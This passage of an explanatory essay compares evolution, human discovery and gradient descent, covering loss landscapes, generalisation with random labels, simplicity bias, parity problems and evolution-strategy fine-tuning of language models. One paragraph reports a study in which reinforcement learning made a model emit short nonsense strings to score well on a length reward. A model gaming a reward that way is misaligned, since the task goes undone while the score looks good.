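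Rule and colleagues (2024) studied how people learn more complicated rules in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*. They used 100 rules for turning one list of numbers into another. One rule might turn 4, 7, 2 into 2, 7, 4 and 5, 1, 9 into 9, 1, 5. A computer can search for such a rule by trying short programs first, then longer ones, but the number of programs grows exponentially with their length.

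Rule and colleagues instead made a program that searched through ways of revising programs. It could start with a rule that memorised the examples and then look for patterns in them. It matched people's learning better than the alternatives did and needed orders of magnitude less search. Its computation was also consistent with how long people have to think. A model can make the same judgements as people without working as they do, but this one shows how much the choice of steps can matter. A search that can replace a whole repeated pattern at once may reach in one step a rule that would take many steps if it changed one symbol at a time.

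### Whether human discovery is a separate success

One objection is that evolution and culture had already done most of the searching. People inherit brains that expect objects and causes, and they learn the results of earlier searches at school. Dubey and colleagues' players were much slower without their usual expectations. If those expectations explain the success, human discovery may be just another result of evolution. Rich and colleagues similarly criticized theories of the mind that leave the hard part to evolution.

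The objection is right that the successes of evolution and science aren't independent, so counting them as two separate confirmations would be a mistake. If evolution had needed 1 in 10^20 luck to produce a brain that can do science, that brain's achievements wouldn't make the luck any less necessary. They also can't show that a learner without suitable biases would succeed.

But a bias doesn't supply the answer to a problem. No ancestor gained an advantage from knowing the structure of DNA, so evolution can't have selected brains for knowing it. At most, evolution supplied a way of searching that also works on problems it wasn't selected to solve. Bramley and colleagues' participants likewise had to find out which parts of an unfamiliar system were connected, since they couldn't have inherited or been taught this knowledge.

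Culture doesn't remove the need for search either. Somebody had to discover what schools now teach, usually by improving on earlier discoveries. Culture is therefore a cumulative search too, but it keeps partial successes in books and tools instead of genes. It is also much faster than evolution. People went from the first powered aircraft to the Moon in 66 years. The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks that learning within a person's lifetime is a better comparison for training neural networks than evolution is.

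Human discovery also largely avoids the problem of observer selection. People needed intelligence to ask these questions, but they could have existed without penicillin or general relativity, just as they could have existed without echolocation. These discoveries are therefore evidence that the search was reasonably likely to succeed, given a human brain and a scientific culture. That evidence applies only to the kinds of problem people have solved. Despite decades of trying, mathematicians still can't factor large numbers quickly with an ordinary computer, even though anybody can check a proposed answer by multiplying.

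## Experiments on why gradient descent succeeds in neural networks

In 1988 the computer scientists Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether a neural network with only three units can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is NP-hard but its solutions are quick to check. A unit, the basic component of a network, multiplies each of its inputs by a parameter called a weight, adds up the results and computes its output from the total. In their network, two units received the inputs and a third combined their outputs. Under standard assumptions, no method can quickly fit even this tiny network to every set of examples the network can fit, yet engineers routinely train networks with billions of weights.

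Like the other intractability proofs, this one concerns the hardest cases. It also fixes the size of the network in advance. An engineer who finds a network hard to train can use a bigger one, which enlarges the search space but often makes the search easier.

### Why training rarely gets stuck

Gradient descent stops where the slope is zero in every direction. That point may be a poor local minimum, the loss landscape's equivalent of a low fitness peak. For years, many researchers expected networks to end up in one.

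In 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued that large networks have far more saddle points than poor local minima. A saddle point is like a mountain pass, where the ground rises in some directions and falls in others. A flat point is a local minimum only if the ground rises in every direction. If a coin toss decided whether the ground rose or fell in each direction, about one flat point in a million would be a minimum in 20 dimensions, and practically none would be in 10,000 dimensions.

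The coin-toss model is too simple, because it implies that good minima hardly exist either. But Dauphin and colleagues also examined flat points in small networks trained on images. They found that flat points with higher loss had a larger share of directions in which the loss decreased. A search can therefore usually keep reducing the loss while it is high, and most of the points where it can't have low loss.

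Saddle points can still slow gradient descent a lot, because the slope near them is almost zero. Simon Du and colleagues proved in 2017 that plain gradient descent can take exponentially long to get past them, whereas adding small random disturbances avoids the delay. In practice, engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is already somewhat random because it estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step.

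In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) found simple curves between separately trained solutions along which the accuracy hardly changed. Researchers used to picture such solutions in separate valleys. Felix Draxler and colleagues found similar paths in the same year, using a method from chemistry for working out how molecules change shape. The straight line between two solutions usually crosses a region of high loss, so a map with few dimensions would show a ridge between them. The other dimensions provide a way round it, much as extra positions can open detours around a trap in a fitness landscape.

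The shape of the landscape also depends on engineers' choices. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) mention in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* that networks are easier to train with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer unchanged. Engineers keep designs that train well and drop the others, so the networks in use today are not a fair sample of all possible networks. Their success is weak evidence about what gradient descent would do in a landscape that nobody had chosen.

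### How extra parameters can help

A small example shows why a larger network may be easier to train. Suppose a network should output 1 whether its input is 1 or −1. Each unit, called a ReLU unit, multiplies the input by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 if it isn't. The network's output is the sum of the units' outputs. Two units are enough, one with a weight of 1 and the other with a weight of −1.

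Suppose that each weight starts at either 0.1 or −0.1, at random. If the two weights have opposite signs, gradient descent pushes them apart until both answers are right. But if both start at 0.1, the network outputs 0 for an input of −1, and a small change to either weight leaves that output at 0, so gradient descent can't correct the mistake. Training raises the weights until they add up to 1, which gives the right answer for an input of 1, and then it stops. Training also fails if both weights start at −0.1, so half of all starting points fail. With ten units, training fails only if all ten weights start with the same sign, and the chance of that is 2 in 1,024.

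In 2018 Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir proved that networks much like this one, with 6 to 20 units, can have poor local minima even when the correct answers were produced by another network of the same size. In their experiments, training often ended in such a minimum, but much less often when the network was slightly larger than necessary.

Enough extra units can guarantee that a network can fit its training data. Suppose there are n training examples and the units in one layer produce at least n independent patterns of output across them. Fitting the examples then means solving n linear equations for the weights that combine these outputs. There are at least n such weights, and a solution exists whatever the correct answers are. The squared error is a bowl-shaped function of those weights, so gradient descent on them alone will bring the error to zero. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic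 Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, apply an earlier theorem of this kind to LeNet, a small image-recognition network from 1998. They conclude that its standard version can fit any labels for 576 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

Around 2019 several groups extended such guarantees to gradient descent on all the layers of a very wide network. When a network has enough units, each weight has to change only slightly to fit the data, so the output stays close to a linear function of the weights and the landscape again resembles a bowl. But the proofs require networks far wider than those engineers use, and real training often changes the weights a lot. The proofs show that a huge space can be easy to search, but they don't fully explain why ordinary networks train so well.

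### Random labels

Engineers want a network that fits its training examples and also generalises, which means giving correct answers for examples it hasn't seen. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues separated fitting from generalising with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as birds and ships. They replaced the correct labels of the 50,000 training photographs with random ones and trained a standard network on the relabelled photographs.

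There are 10^50,000 ways to label 50,000 photographs when each can have one of ten labels, yet SGD found parameters that reproduced the random labels perfectly. Random labels contain no pattern that could help with new photographs, so the network could expect to label only 10% of those correctly. The same type of network also fitted the true labels perfectly when trained on them, and it then generalised well.

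So the search through parameter settings can succeed completely without producing any general knowledge. The possible answers on new data form a second enormous space. For example, 10,000 test photographs in ten categories can be labelled in 10^10,000 ways, and a flexible network could give any of a huge number of these labellings and still answer perfectly on the training set. Only a tiny share of the labellings are mostly right. The training loss doesn't measure which one the network gives, because it is calculated without the test photographs. The network's good answers must therefore come from an inductive bias that happens to suit real photographs.

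Statisticians traditionally supplied a bias by limiting the number of parameters, so that a model couldn't fit arbitrary labels. Neural networks have more parameters than such a limit would allow. In the experiments in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data. Researchers have since disagreed about how much of the bias comes from gradient descent and how much from the network's design, or architecture.

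### Training by guesswork

*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested the role of gradient descent by training networks without it. Its guess-and-check method draws every weight at random, keeps the network if it gets all the training examples right, and otherwise starts again. This is the blind search that counting arguments assume, so it finds each type of solution in proportion to how much of the space that type takes up.

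The volume hypothesis holds that solutions that generalise well take up much more of the parameter space than solutions that fit the training data but generalise badly. If this is true, gradient descent doesn't need a special tendency to find good solutions, because most of the solutions it could find are good. A related idea is that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. Flat minima are regions where the parameters can change somewhat without raising the loss, so they take up more space than sharp minima. According to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), the evidence that they generalise better is fairly robust, despite some counterexamples.

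Guess-and-check is practical only for tiny training sets. Getting 16 examples right by tossing a coin for each takes about 65,000 attempts on average, and 32 examples take about four billion. According to Chiang and colleagues' slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, the experiments used 2 to 32 training images from two categories and a version of LeNet with more than 10,000 parameters. This network could classify every training image correctly and still misclassify 10,000 test images, so very bad solutions existed. But the randomly guessed networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD.

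Chiang and colleagues compared networks only with others of similar loss, after adjusting for the size of their weights. A network can get an image right narrowly or by a wide margin, and a wider margin gives a lower loss. The researchers acknowledge in the slides that SGD would do much better without grouping networks by loss, because guessing mostly finds solutions with higher losses. In a second set of slides, *Loss Landscapes are all you need* (2023), they list as a limitation that they showed no direct link between gradient descent and volume.

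Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment and concluded that the earlier study had started SGD from unsuitable weights. They trained 2,000 LeNet networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With those starting weights, SGD got 83.6% of the test images right, and guessing weights at random got 82.8%. When they scaled the starting weights in the usual way, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%.

Large starting weights hurt SGD because they make the network's outputs large. If the network gets an example right by a margin of m, the loss is log(1 + e^−m), and its slope with respect to m has size 1/(1 + e^m). That size falls from 0.27 at a margin of 1 to about 0.00005 at a margin of 10, so as soon as the network had the labels right, training almost stopped. Guessing doesn't have this problem, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of this network by the same positive number doesn't change which category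 the network chooses.

A coin toss would get 50% of the images right, so the guessed networks' 82.8% shows that the architecture has a strong and useful bias of its own. But SGD with suitable starting weights eliminated nearly four fifths of the remaining errors. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks, which already got every training image right, and it improved almost all of them. They conclude that the best solutions take up only a small part of the space of solutions, which contradicts the strong form of the volume hypothesis.

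They then varied the size of the network. Wider networks, with more units in each layer, generalised better when SGD trained them. Guessed networks generalised about the same at every width, and the chance that a guess fitted the training data didn't change. The benefit of width in these experiments must therefore have come from SGD, which found solutions with wider margins in wider networks. Adding more layers made guessed networks generalise worse, while SGD's networks either got worse or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture, but they don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do very well when they have more data.

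The effects of size also depend on the task. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander and colleagues studied matrix factorisation, a simplified type of network that reconstructs a table of numbers from limited information about it. They proved that guess-and-check generalises worse as such a network gets wider but better as it gets deeper. The width result supports Peleg and Hein's case for gradient descent, while the depth result is the opposite of what the LeNet experiments showed.

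### A built-in preference for simple rules

One proposed source of the architecture's bias is a preference for simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this preference in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using a problem small enough to list every possible input. Their networks had to learn a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer from seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 128 combinations of inputs, so there are 2^128 possible rules, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers trained networks on 64 combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 rules fit any such training set perfectly. A learner that chose among them at random would do no better on the test than a coin toss.

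Mingard and colleagues filled a network with random weights 100 million times and recorded which rule it computed each time. A given simple rule came up far more often than a given complicated one. They measured a rule's complexity, K, with a method based on how much the list of its 128 answers can be compressed. The number of rules with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, but the chance that a random network computes any particular one of them falls roughly as 2^−K.

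These two effects cancel out. There are about 2^80 times as many rules of complexity 100 as of complexity 20, but each one is about 2^80 times less likely, so a random network is about as likely to compute a rule of complexity 100 as one of complexity 20. A slightly weaker preference for simplicity can make complex rules more likely overall. If the chance of each rule of complexity K fell only as 2^(−0.9K), rules of complexity 100 would together be 256 times as likely as rules of complexity 20.

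Mingard and colleagues tested this by using larger random weights, which weakened the preference. The simplest rules were still about 10^25 times as likely as an average rule, but that wasn't enough to offset the much greater number of complicated rules. Networks trained with SGD from these weights still fitted all 64 training examples, but when the true rule was simple, they generalised much worse than networks that started with smaller weights. Both types of network did badly when the true rule was very complicated. This is consistent with No Free Lunch, which implies that a preference for simplicity helps only when the problem is simple.

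Larger starting weights also change how SGD behaves, as Peleg and Hein's experiment showed, so this wasn't a pure test of the architecture. But Mingard and colleagues also used random networks to predict the complexity of the rules SGD would find. They combined how often random networks computed rules of each complexity with how likely such rules were to fit the training data. The prediction closely matched what SGD found. In 2021 Mingard and others had reported a similar match for several architectures and datasets. Peleg and Hein object that the 2021 work relied on an approximation for infinitely wide networks, which may not apply to practical ones.

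The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because they partly ask different questions. Mingard and colleagues ask why large networks generalise at all, which they distinguish from how to improve a network that already generalises. They say the optimiser may matter a good deal for the second question, and that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases the optimiser adds. In Peleg and Hein's numbers, the first question is about the rise from 50% to 83%, and the second about the rise from 83% to 96%.

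It is less clear why random networks are biased towards simple rules. Part of the reason may be that layers can lose information but can't recover it. If one layer gives the same output for two inputs, every later layer does too. In *Why AI works* (2026), Fink derives an exponential bias towards simple functions from the repeated use of simple logical rules in a fully connected structure. According to the announcement of his talk *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (2026), at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, depth provably creates the bias in one solvable model. But depth doesn't always have this effect. In networks with large random weights, each layer can push similar inputs further apart, and Mingard and colleagues found that adding layers to such networks made generalisation worse.

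### What changes with more data

All the guess-and-check experiments used very few images. Fitting 600 images in ten categories by chance would take about 10^600 attempts, so studying random solutions for larger training sets requires another method. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) borrowed a method from physics that estimates how common rare states are. They simplified the networks by restricting each weight to 1 or −1. The smallest network had 75,958 weights, which gives about 10^22,866 possible settings.

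Their program changes a few weights at a time and keeps updating an estimate of how many settings of the weights have each combination of training accuracy and test accuracy. It always accepts a move to a combination that seems rarer than the current one, but accepts a move to one that seems 1,000 times as common only once in 1,000 attempts. The program therefore spends about as much time on rare combinations as on common ones and eventually collects enough information about the extremely rare networks that fit every training image.

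Pakman and colleagues tried three architectures on MNIST and on a similar collection of clothing images, with 30, 300 and 600 training images. SGD's advantage over a typical random solution generally shrank as the training set grew. This may explain why earlier experiments seemed to conflict. Peleg and Hein found a large advantage with at most 32 images, while Yang and colleagues used much more data and found that, in many cases, typical low-loss networks generalised as well as SGD's or better. But even 600 images are only 1% of the MNIST training set, and Pakman and colleagues restricted weights to two values, which engineers rarely do. The trend may therefore not continue in ordinary large networks.

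More data should help random solutions because it eliminates bad rules much faster than good ones. Suppose one rule misclassifies about 20% of all images and another misclassifies about 2%. The first has about a 0.1% chance of getting all 30 images in a random training set right, compared with 55% for the second. With 300 images, the chances fall to about 1 in 10^29 and 1 in 400. This effect doesn't depend on the method used to find the remaining rules.

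This works only if good rules take up enough of the space. Madhow and Wang (2026) prove in *Deep lifts* that they can, even in a network far larger than the problem requires. Suppose a small network with w units in each layer could explain the data, while the actual network has W units in each of D layers. To make the large network imitate the small one, you can choose w units in each layer, give them suitable weights, set all connections into them from the other units to about zero, and disconnect the other units from the final output. The remaining weights can take any values.

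This fixes only about w × W × D of the W × W × D weights. If w is 10, W is 1,000 and D is 10, that is about 100,000 weights out of 10 million. Madhow and Wang show that the number of examples a random solution needs to generalise depends on the smaller figure, multiplied by a factor for the small network's depth and some minor terms. As with the extra tile in the self-assembly model, the unused parts of the network make the space larger without making good solutions correspondingly rarer. The guarantee still holds if some of the training labels are corrupted, although the possible error grows with their number.

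Madhow and Wang study random solutions to find out how much generalisation doesn't depend on the optimiser. They don't claim that SGD picks solutions at random. Their guarantee also gets weaker as W increases, so it can't explain why networks trained with SGD often improve when engineers widen them. A full explanation probably also has to include the data. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026) prove in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* that for some two-layer networks, generalisation depends on how many dimensions the data vary in, which may be far fewer than the number of inputs.

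### Guessing near a trained network

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that guess-and-check, which nobody would expect to produce a large language model from scratch, works surprisingly well at improving one that is already trained. They added small random amounts to all the parameters of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and checked whether the altered models did better on particular tasks, such as mathematical puzzles. In larger models, a larger share of the random changes improved the score. Most of these changes helped with some tasks and made others worse.

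Gan and Isola turned this into a training method. It tries thousands of random changes to a trained model at once, keeps the best 50 or so altered models, and chooses each answer by a vote among their outputs. With the same amount of training computation, it mostly matched or outperformed standard methods of adapting a trained model to a task. However, it needs about 50 times as much computation to answer a question, and some of the improvement came from better formatted answers rather than better reasoning.

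The effect also appeared in a small network that predicts how a curve continues. When the network had first been trained on several kinds of curve, random changes to it produced many different continuations, some of which matched a new straight line well. In an untrained network, similar changes had almost no effect on the output. A network trained only on straight lines already predicted them almost perfectly, so random changes could not improve it.

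These results fit Maynard Smith's point about neighbours. Good language models are extremely rare among all parameter settings, but a large trained model has many neighbours that are better at a given task. Gradient descent still has to find the trained model first.

### Parity and the limits of gradient descent

Gradient descent can also fail completely on small problems. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks on parity rules, where the correct output depends on whether a hidden subset of the inputs contains an odd or an even number of ones. A network with d inputs had 10d hidden units, enough to compute any parity rule. Training became harder as d increased, and at around 30 inputs the network was still no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

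That network has only about 9,600 parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and there are about a billion parity rules for 30 inputs. The size of the search space therefore had little to do with the failure. Solutions existed, but the slopes gave the search hardly any direction, as the proof about average scores would suggest. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes that the slopes for individual examples could reveal the rule, but the ordinary networks in the experiment evidently didn't use them that way.

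*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) reports that many kinds of network can learn a parity rule if it depends on only a few of the inputs. On small problems with k relevant inputs out of n, the number of training steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. If that power is k itself, doubling n multiplies the number of steps by eight when k is 3 and by about 1,000 when k is 10. This growth rate is close to the theoretical minimum for learners that rely on averages.

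The networks' accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly, but Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that SGD was making gradual progress, not searching at random. The average slope is slightly different for the inputs that matter, so SGD gradually strengthens their weights, although the loss and the error rate hardly change until those weights are strong enough to work together. In terms of Arthur's lock, the accuracy score hardly changes until the whole phrase is nearly right, but the slope provides a very faint click for each correct letter. When many inputs matter, the clicks become too faint to use.

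The same rule could be much easier to learn if each training example showed whether the count was odd or even after every input, not just after the last. The network would then have to learn only how each answer depends on the previous one and the next input. Training would reward each step separately, as the Avida experiment rewarded the simpler operations that led to EQU, and the network could learn a 30-input rule as 30 small ones.

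## How closely gradient descent resembles evolution

Gradient descent calculates slopes and natural selection doesn't, so the success of one might be poor evidence about the other. The best argument that they are alike comes from a proof that blind mutation and selection can follow a slope without calculating it.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a simple way of training a single network by mutation. Each step adds a small random number to every weight and measures the change in the loss. If the loss doesn't rise, the mutation stays. If it rises by ΔU, the mutation stays with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β means stricter selection. They proved that when mutations are small, each weight changes on average by

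−(βσ²/2) × the slope of the loss for that weight

per step, where σ is the typical size of a mutation. This is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, plus random noise.

We can see why by considering a single weight. Suppose the loss rises with slope g as the weight increases. A mutation of −ε always survives, while a mutation of +ε raises the loss by about gε and survives with probability about 1 − βgε. The two are equally likely, so the average move is half of −ε + ε(1 − βgε), which is −βgε²/2. Averaging over mutations of different sizes replaces ε² with σ².

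If β is infinite, no mutation that raises the loss survives. The average move then still points straight down the slope, but its length is about 0.4σ regardless of how steep the slope is.

Whitelam and colleagues tested this on a network with 90 weights that had to reproduce a sine curve. Individual runs with mutations wandered around the path that gradient descent took from the same starting weights, and the average of 1,000 runs followed that path closely. The same happened in a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. When the researchers allowed some harmful mutations to survive, individual runs looked little like gradient descent, but their average still roughly matched it.

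The proof requires mutations so small that the loss is almost a straight line across each one. With larger mutations, the search can still learn but no longer approximates gradient descent, and with very large ones it stops learning. Biological mutations can't be arbitrarily small, because DNA comes in whole letters and changing a single one can ruin a protein. The proof also doesn't cover populations whose members exchange genes.

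But selection within a population follows a slope of its own. If a variant has an advantage s and a share p of the population carries it, Arthur gives the change in p per generation as

sp(1 − p) / (1 + sp).

If a share p of the population carries a variant with fitness advantage s, the population's average fitness is 1 + sp, which has slope s with respect to p. The variant's share therefore changes in the direction that raises average fitness, at a rate that depends on both the slope and p(1 − p). With a 10% advantage, a variant that half the population carries rises to 52.4% in one generation. If nobody carries the variant, p stays at zero, however useful the variant would be. Gradient descent doesn't have this restriction, because it can calculate which way to change a weight without first trying the change.

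### What it costs to search without slopes

The two methods can follow the same path but need very different numbers of steps. In the test with 90 weights, gradient descent took a million steps, while each run with mutations took ten million to get equally far. Averaging 1,000 runs took ten billion mutations. Whitelam and colleagues chose tiny mutations to test their theory, not to train the network efficiently. But black-box search, which can score candidates but can't calculate slopes, also has a disadvantage that grows with the size of the network.

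Suppose a network has d parameters and a search picks a random direction to change them in. A direction of length 1 consists of d numbers whose squares add up to 1. Since no parameter is special, each square is 1/d on average, and so is the square of the component along the direction in which the loss falls fastest. The squared slope in a random direction is therefore, on average, 1/d of the squared slope in the steepest direction. The square matters because, if the loss curves equally in every direction, the best improvement available along a direction is proportional to the squared slope in that direction.

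GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so a random direction would give on average one 175-billionth of the improvement of the steepest direction. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 94,000 updates, so a search along random directions would need about 1.6 × 10^16 updates. At one update a second, that would take about 520 million years.

Backpropagation works backwards through the network's layers and calculates the slope of the loss for every parameter at once, typically with about three times the computation needed to calculate the loss alone. In a model with 175 billion parameters, getting the same information by changing one parameter at a time would take 175 billion tests.

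Mutations arise without regard to whether they will help, but evolution partly makes up for this by testing many in parallel. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each of which can change to three others, so about 9 billion single-letter changes are possible. About 130 million babies are born each year with at least 100 new mutations each, or at least 13 billion in total. A typical single-letter change therefore now arises more than once a year somewhere in the world. A population with only 10,000 births per generation would take about 9,000 generations to produce 9 billion mutations. Backpropagation provides comparable information about a network's parameters at every update.

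### Tuning billions of parameters by trial and error

This calculation suggests that black-box search should be hopeless for large language models. However, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, used it to adapt models with up to 66 billion parameters to tasks such as answering questions about a text. Their method, MeZO, picks a random direction, measures the loss a short step forwards and backwards along it, and moves towards the side with the lower loss, in proportion to the difference.

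On a model with 13 billion parameters, MeZO came within one percentage point of ordinary gradient training, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks, and fell short by 3 to 14 points on the other four. It took 20,000 steps where gradient training took 625, which is 32 times as many rather than billions of times as many. Its main attraction is saving memory, because backpropagation has to store many intermediate results. One graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory could tune a model with 30 billion parameters using MeZO, but only one with 2.7 billion using backpropagation and a standard optimiser.

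Evolution strategies, a related family of methods, try many random changes at once and combine them according to their scores. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues used one to train networks to play games and control simulated bodies. It worked about as well as reinforcement learning, which lets a model try different actions and makes those that score well more likely. These early experiments tried 10,000 or more changes at a time on networks with at most a few million parameters, so researchers expected evolution strategies to fail on much larger networks.

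Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used an evolution strategy with a population of only 30 to tune language models with up to 8 billion parameters. In their main task, a model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. One model with 7 billion parameters solved 31.2% of the problems before tuning, at most 55.1% after reinforcement learning, and 66.8% after the evolution strategy. The evolution strategy did better than reinforcement learning on all seven models, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning settings for each model and used the same settings for every run of their own method.

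Qiu and colleagues compared two kinds of trial and error, so their result doesn't show that trial and error beats an exact slope. An answer to such a problem is either right or wrong, so the score has no slope that backpropagation can calculate directly. Reinforcement learning estimates one by sampling different answers, whereas the evolution strategy samples different parameters.

The two methods also reached similar scores with different solutions. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for answers close in length to the shortest correct one. Under some settings, reinforcement learning scored well by producing short strings of nonsense symbols. The evolution strategy scored about as well without doing this. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the evolution strategy favours regions where many nearby networks score well, and that a trick like this rarely survives random changes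 to the parameters. They tested only one model and one simple reward, so the result may not hold more generally.

### Why a population of 30 can be enough

The calculation for GPT-3 assumed that the loss has the same curvature in every direction. Under that assumption, a random step fails mainly because nearly all of it is perpendicular to the gradient, and that part raises the loss. If the loss is nearly flat in most directions, the perpendicular part raises it only slightly, and the search can take much larger steps.

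Malladi and colleagues proved that searching along random directions is slower than gradient descent by a factor that grows with the effective rank, r, rather than the number of parameters, d. The effective rank is the sum of the curvature in all directions divided by the largest curvature in any one direction. If a hundred directions curve equally and the rest are flat, r is 100, however many parameters there are.

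They assumed that r is small, because measuring it in a large language model would take too much computation. Some indirect evidence supports the assumption. Tuning only a small fraction of a model's parameters didn't make MeZO much faster, though it should have if the number of parameters were the main obstacle. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had already found that common language models can be tuned about as well by adjusting a few numbers that together control all the parameters. Gan and Isola cite a 2026 experiment in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to just 13 parameters.

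Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, looked more closely at how a population of 30 can improve 7 billion parameters. They tuned a model to solve small Sudoku puzzles. For most of the training, all 30 altered models in each round did worse than the model they came from, yet that model kept improving.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's score is x − y², and x and y both start at 0. One random change raises x by 0.1 and y by 1, giving a score of −0.9. Another lowers x by 0.1 and raises y by 1, giving −1.1. Both scores are worse than the original 0, but the first is better than the second. Subtracting the second change from the first and halving the result raises x by 0.1 and leaves y alone, so the score rises to 0.1. With 30 random changes, the harmful parts don't cancel exactly, but they shrink on average while the useful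 part remains.

Dailey and colleagues calculate that each update still moves the model about √(7 billion/30), or 15,000, times as far in irrelevant directions as in the direction of improvement. The irrelevant moves partly cancel over time, so if the direction of improvement stayed the same, the ratio would fall to about 700 after 500 updates. A larger population made each update shorter but not much more useful, which fits the idea that a moderate amount of irrelevant movement does little harm.

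Some smaller random changes did improve the model, but training with them made less progress. This is because the scores of similar models vary for reasons unrelated to the general slope, and small changes have effects too small to stand out from this variation.

Despite its name, this method differs from natural selection, which can't subtract one animal's mutations from another's and build a new animal from the result. Under natural selection, if every offspring is less fit than its parent and the parent dies, the population gets worse. So the Sudoku experiment is better evidence for the power of averaging than for survival of the fittest.

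Researchers disagree about how well evolution strategies work. *Hyper-ES* (2026) calls applying them directly to large language models "ineffective and unstable", because nearly all random changes are irrelevant to the task and repeated updates can move a model far from where it started. Dailey and colleagues agree that the changes are almost entirely irrelevant but disagree about the harm this causes, and their successful runs are evidence against calling the method ineffective in general. *Hyper-ES* instead searches only among combinations of directions already known to lower the loss, which makes the search much less blind and therefore less like evolution.

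Most of these successes also started from models that gradient descent had already trained. Malladi and colleagues found that MeZO worked only when they worded the task like the text prediction the model had learned in its original training. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that training a language model from scratch needs large populations, and that methods like MeZO, which test one direction at a time, are unsuitable. Low effective dimension is therefore a much better explanation of how blind search can improve a good model than of how it could find one. Evolution had to do both, although it could start with small genomes and enlarge them.

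### Changing many parts at once

Gradient descent changes every weight in each update, whereas a new mutation usually spreads or disappears because of its own effect. One might infer that gradient descent can build mechanisms whose parts are useless on their own, like Behe's mousetrap, but evolution can't.

But the slope for a weight measures the effect of changing that weight while the others stay fixed. Gradient descent therefore also evaluates each change separately, although it then makes all the changes together. Suppose a network multiplies two weights, a and b, and the product should be 1, so the loss is (ab − 1)². If both weights start at 0, changing either one alone leaves the product at 0, so both slopes are zero and gradient descent never changes either weight.

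If both weights start at 0.01, raising either helps very slightly. With a step size of 0.1, both grow by about 20% per step at first, and as each grows, the slope for the other gets steeper. After 30 steps the product is about 0.92. Gradient descent can build two parts that depend on each other, provided that a little of each is already useful. Evolution needs a similar condition to build an organ by small steps.

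Evolution can escape the point where gradient descent gets stuck in this example. A mutation that changes a from 0 to 1 while b is 0 doesn't change the loss, so it can spread by chance, which biologists call genetic drift. A second mutation can then change b to 1. Engineers get a similar benefit by starting networks with small random weights instead of zeros.

A population can also change many genes at once. In a species that reproduces without sex, useful mutations that arise in different individuals compete, and they can be combined only if one line of descent acquires them all. Sexual reproduction can bring them together in a single descendant, so many useful variants can become common at the same time. But it also breaks up good combinations. If two genes on different chromosomes help only when they occur together, and a parent has one copy of each, a child has a one in four chance of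 inheriting both from that parent. Gradient descent doesn't break up combinations this way.

The more important difference is how small an improvement each process can use. In a population of 10,000, luck in who leaves offspring usually outweighs an advantage of 0.001%, so selection has little effect on whether it spreads. Gradient descent can combine slight improvements from billions of weights in a single update. Random batches and rounding also limit how small an improvement it can use, which is why it fails to learn large parity rules, but ordinary training still uses effects far too small for selection to act on in a small population.

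Simultaneous change isn't unique to gradient descent. In the procedure that Whitelam and colleagues analysed, every mutation alters all the weights and is kept or rejected as a whole. The procedure can therefore accept two changes that are useful only together, although a random mutation is unlikely to contain a particular combination of many changes.

### A fixed loss and a changing environment

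When OpenAI trained GPT-3, the loss always measured how well the network predicted text from the same collection. In evolution, the traits that help a species survive and reproduce can change as the climate changes, food runs out, and predators and parasites evolve.

Such changes can undo earlier progress, but they can also help a population escape from a low peak. Random batches have a similar but milder effect in gradient descent. Each batch gives a slightly different loss landscape, so a point where the loss is flat for one batch may have a slope for the next. But because the batches all come from the same data, the landscape varies around an average instead of shifting permanently.

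Reinforcement learning is closer to evolution. The model learns from answers it produced, so its training data change as it improves. If two models train by competing with each other, each also becomes part of the other's environment.

A fixed loss helps a search make steady progress, but it may reward memorisation, as the experiment with random labels showed. In evolution, every generation faces partly new situations, so an animal can't succeed by memorising the ones its parents met unless those situations recur.

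### What evolution should be compared with

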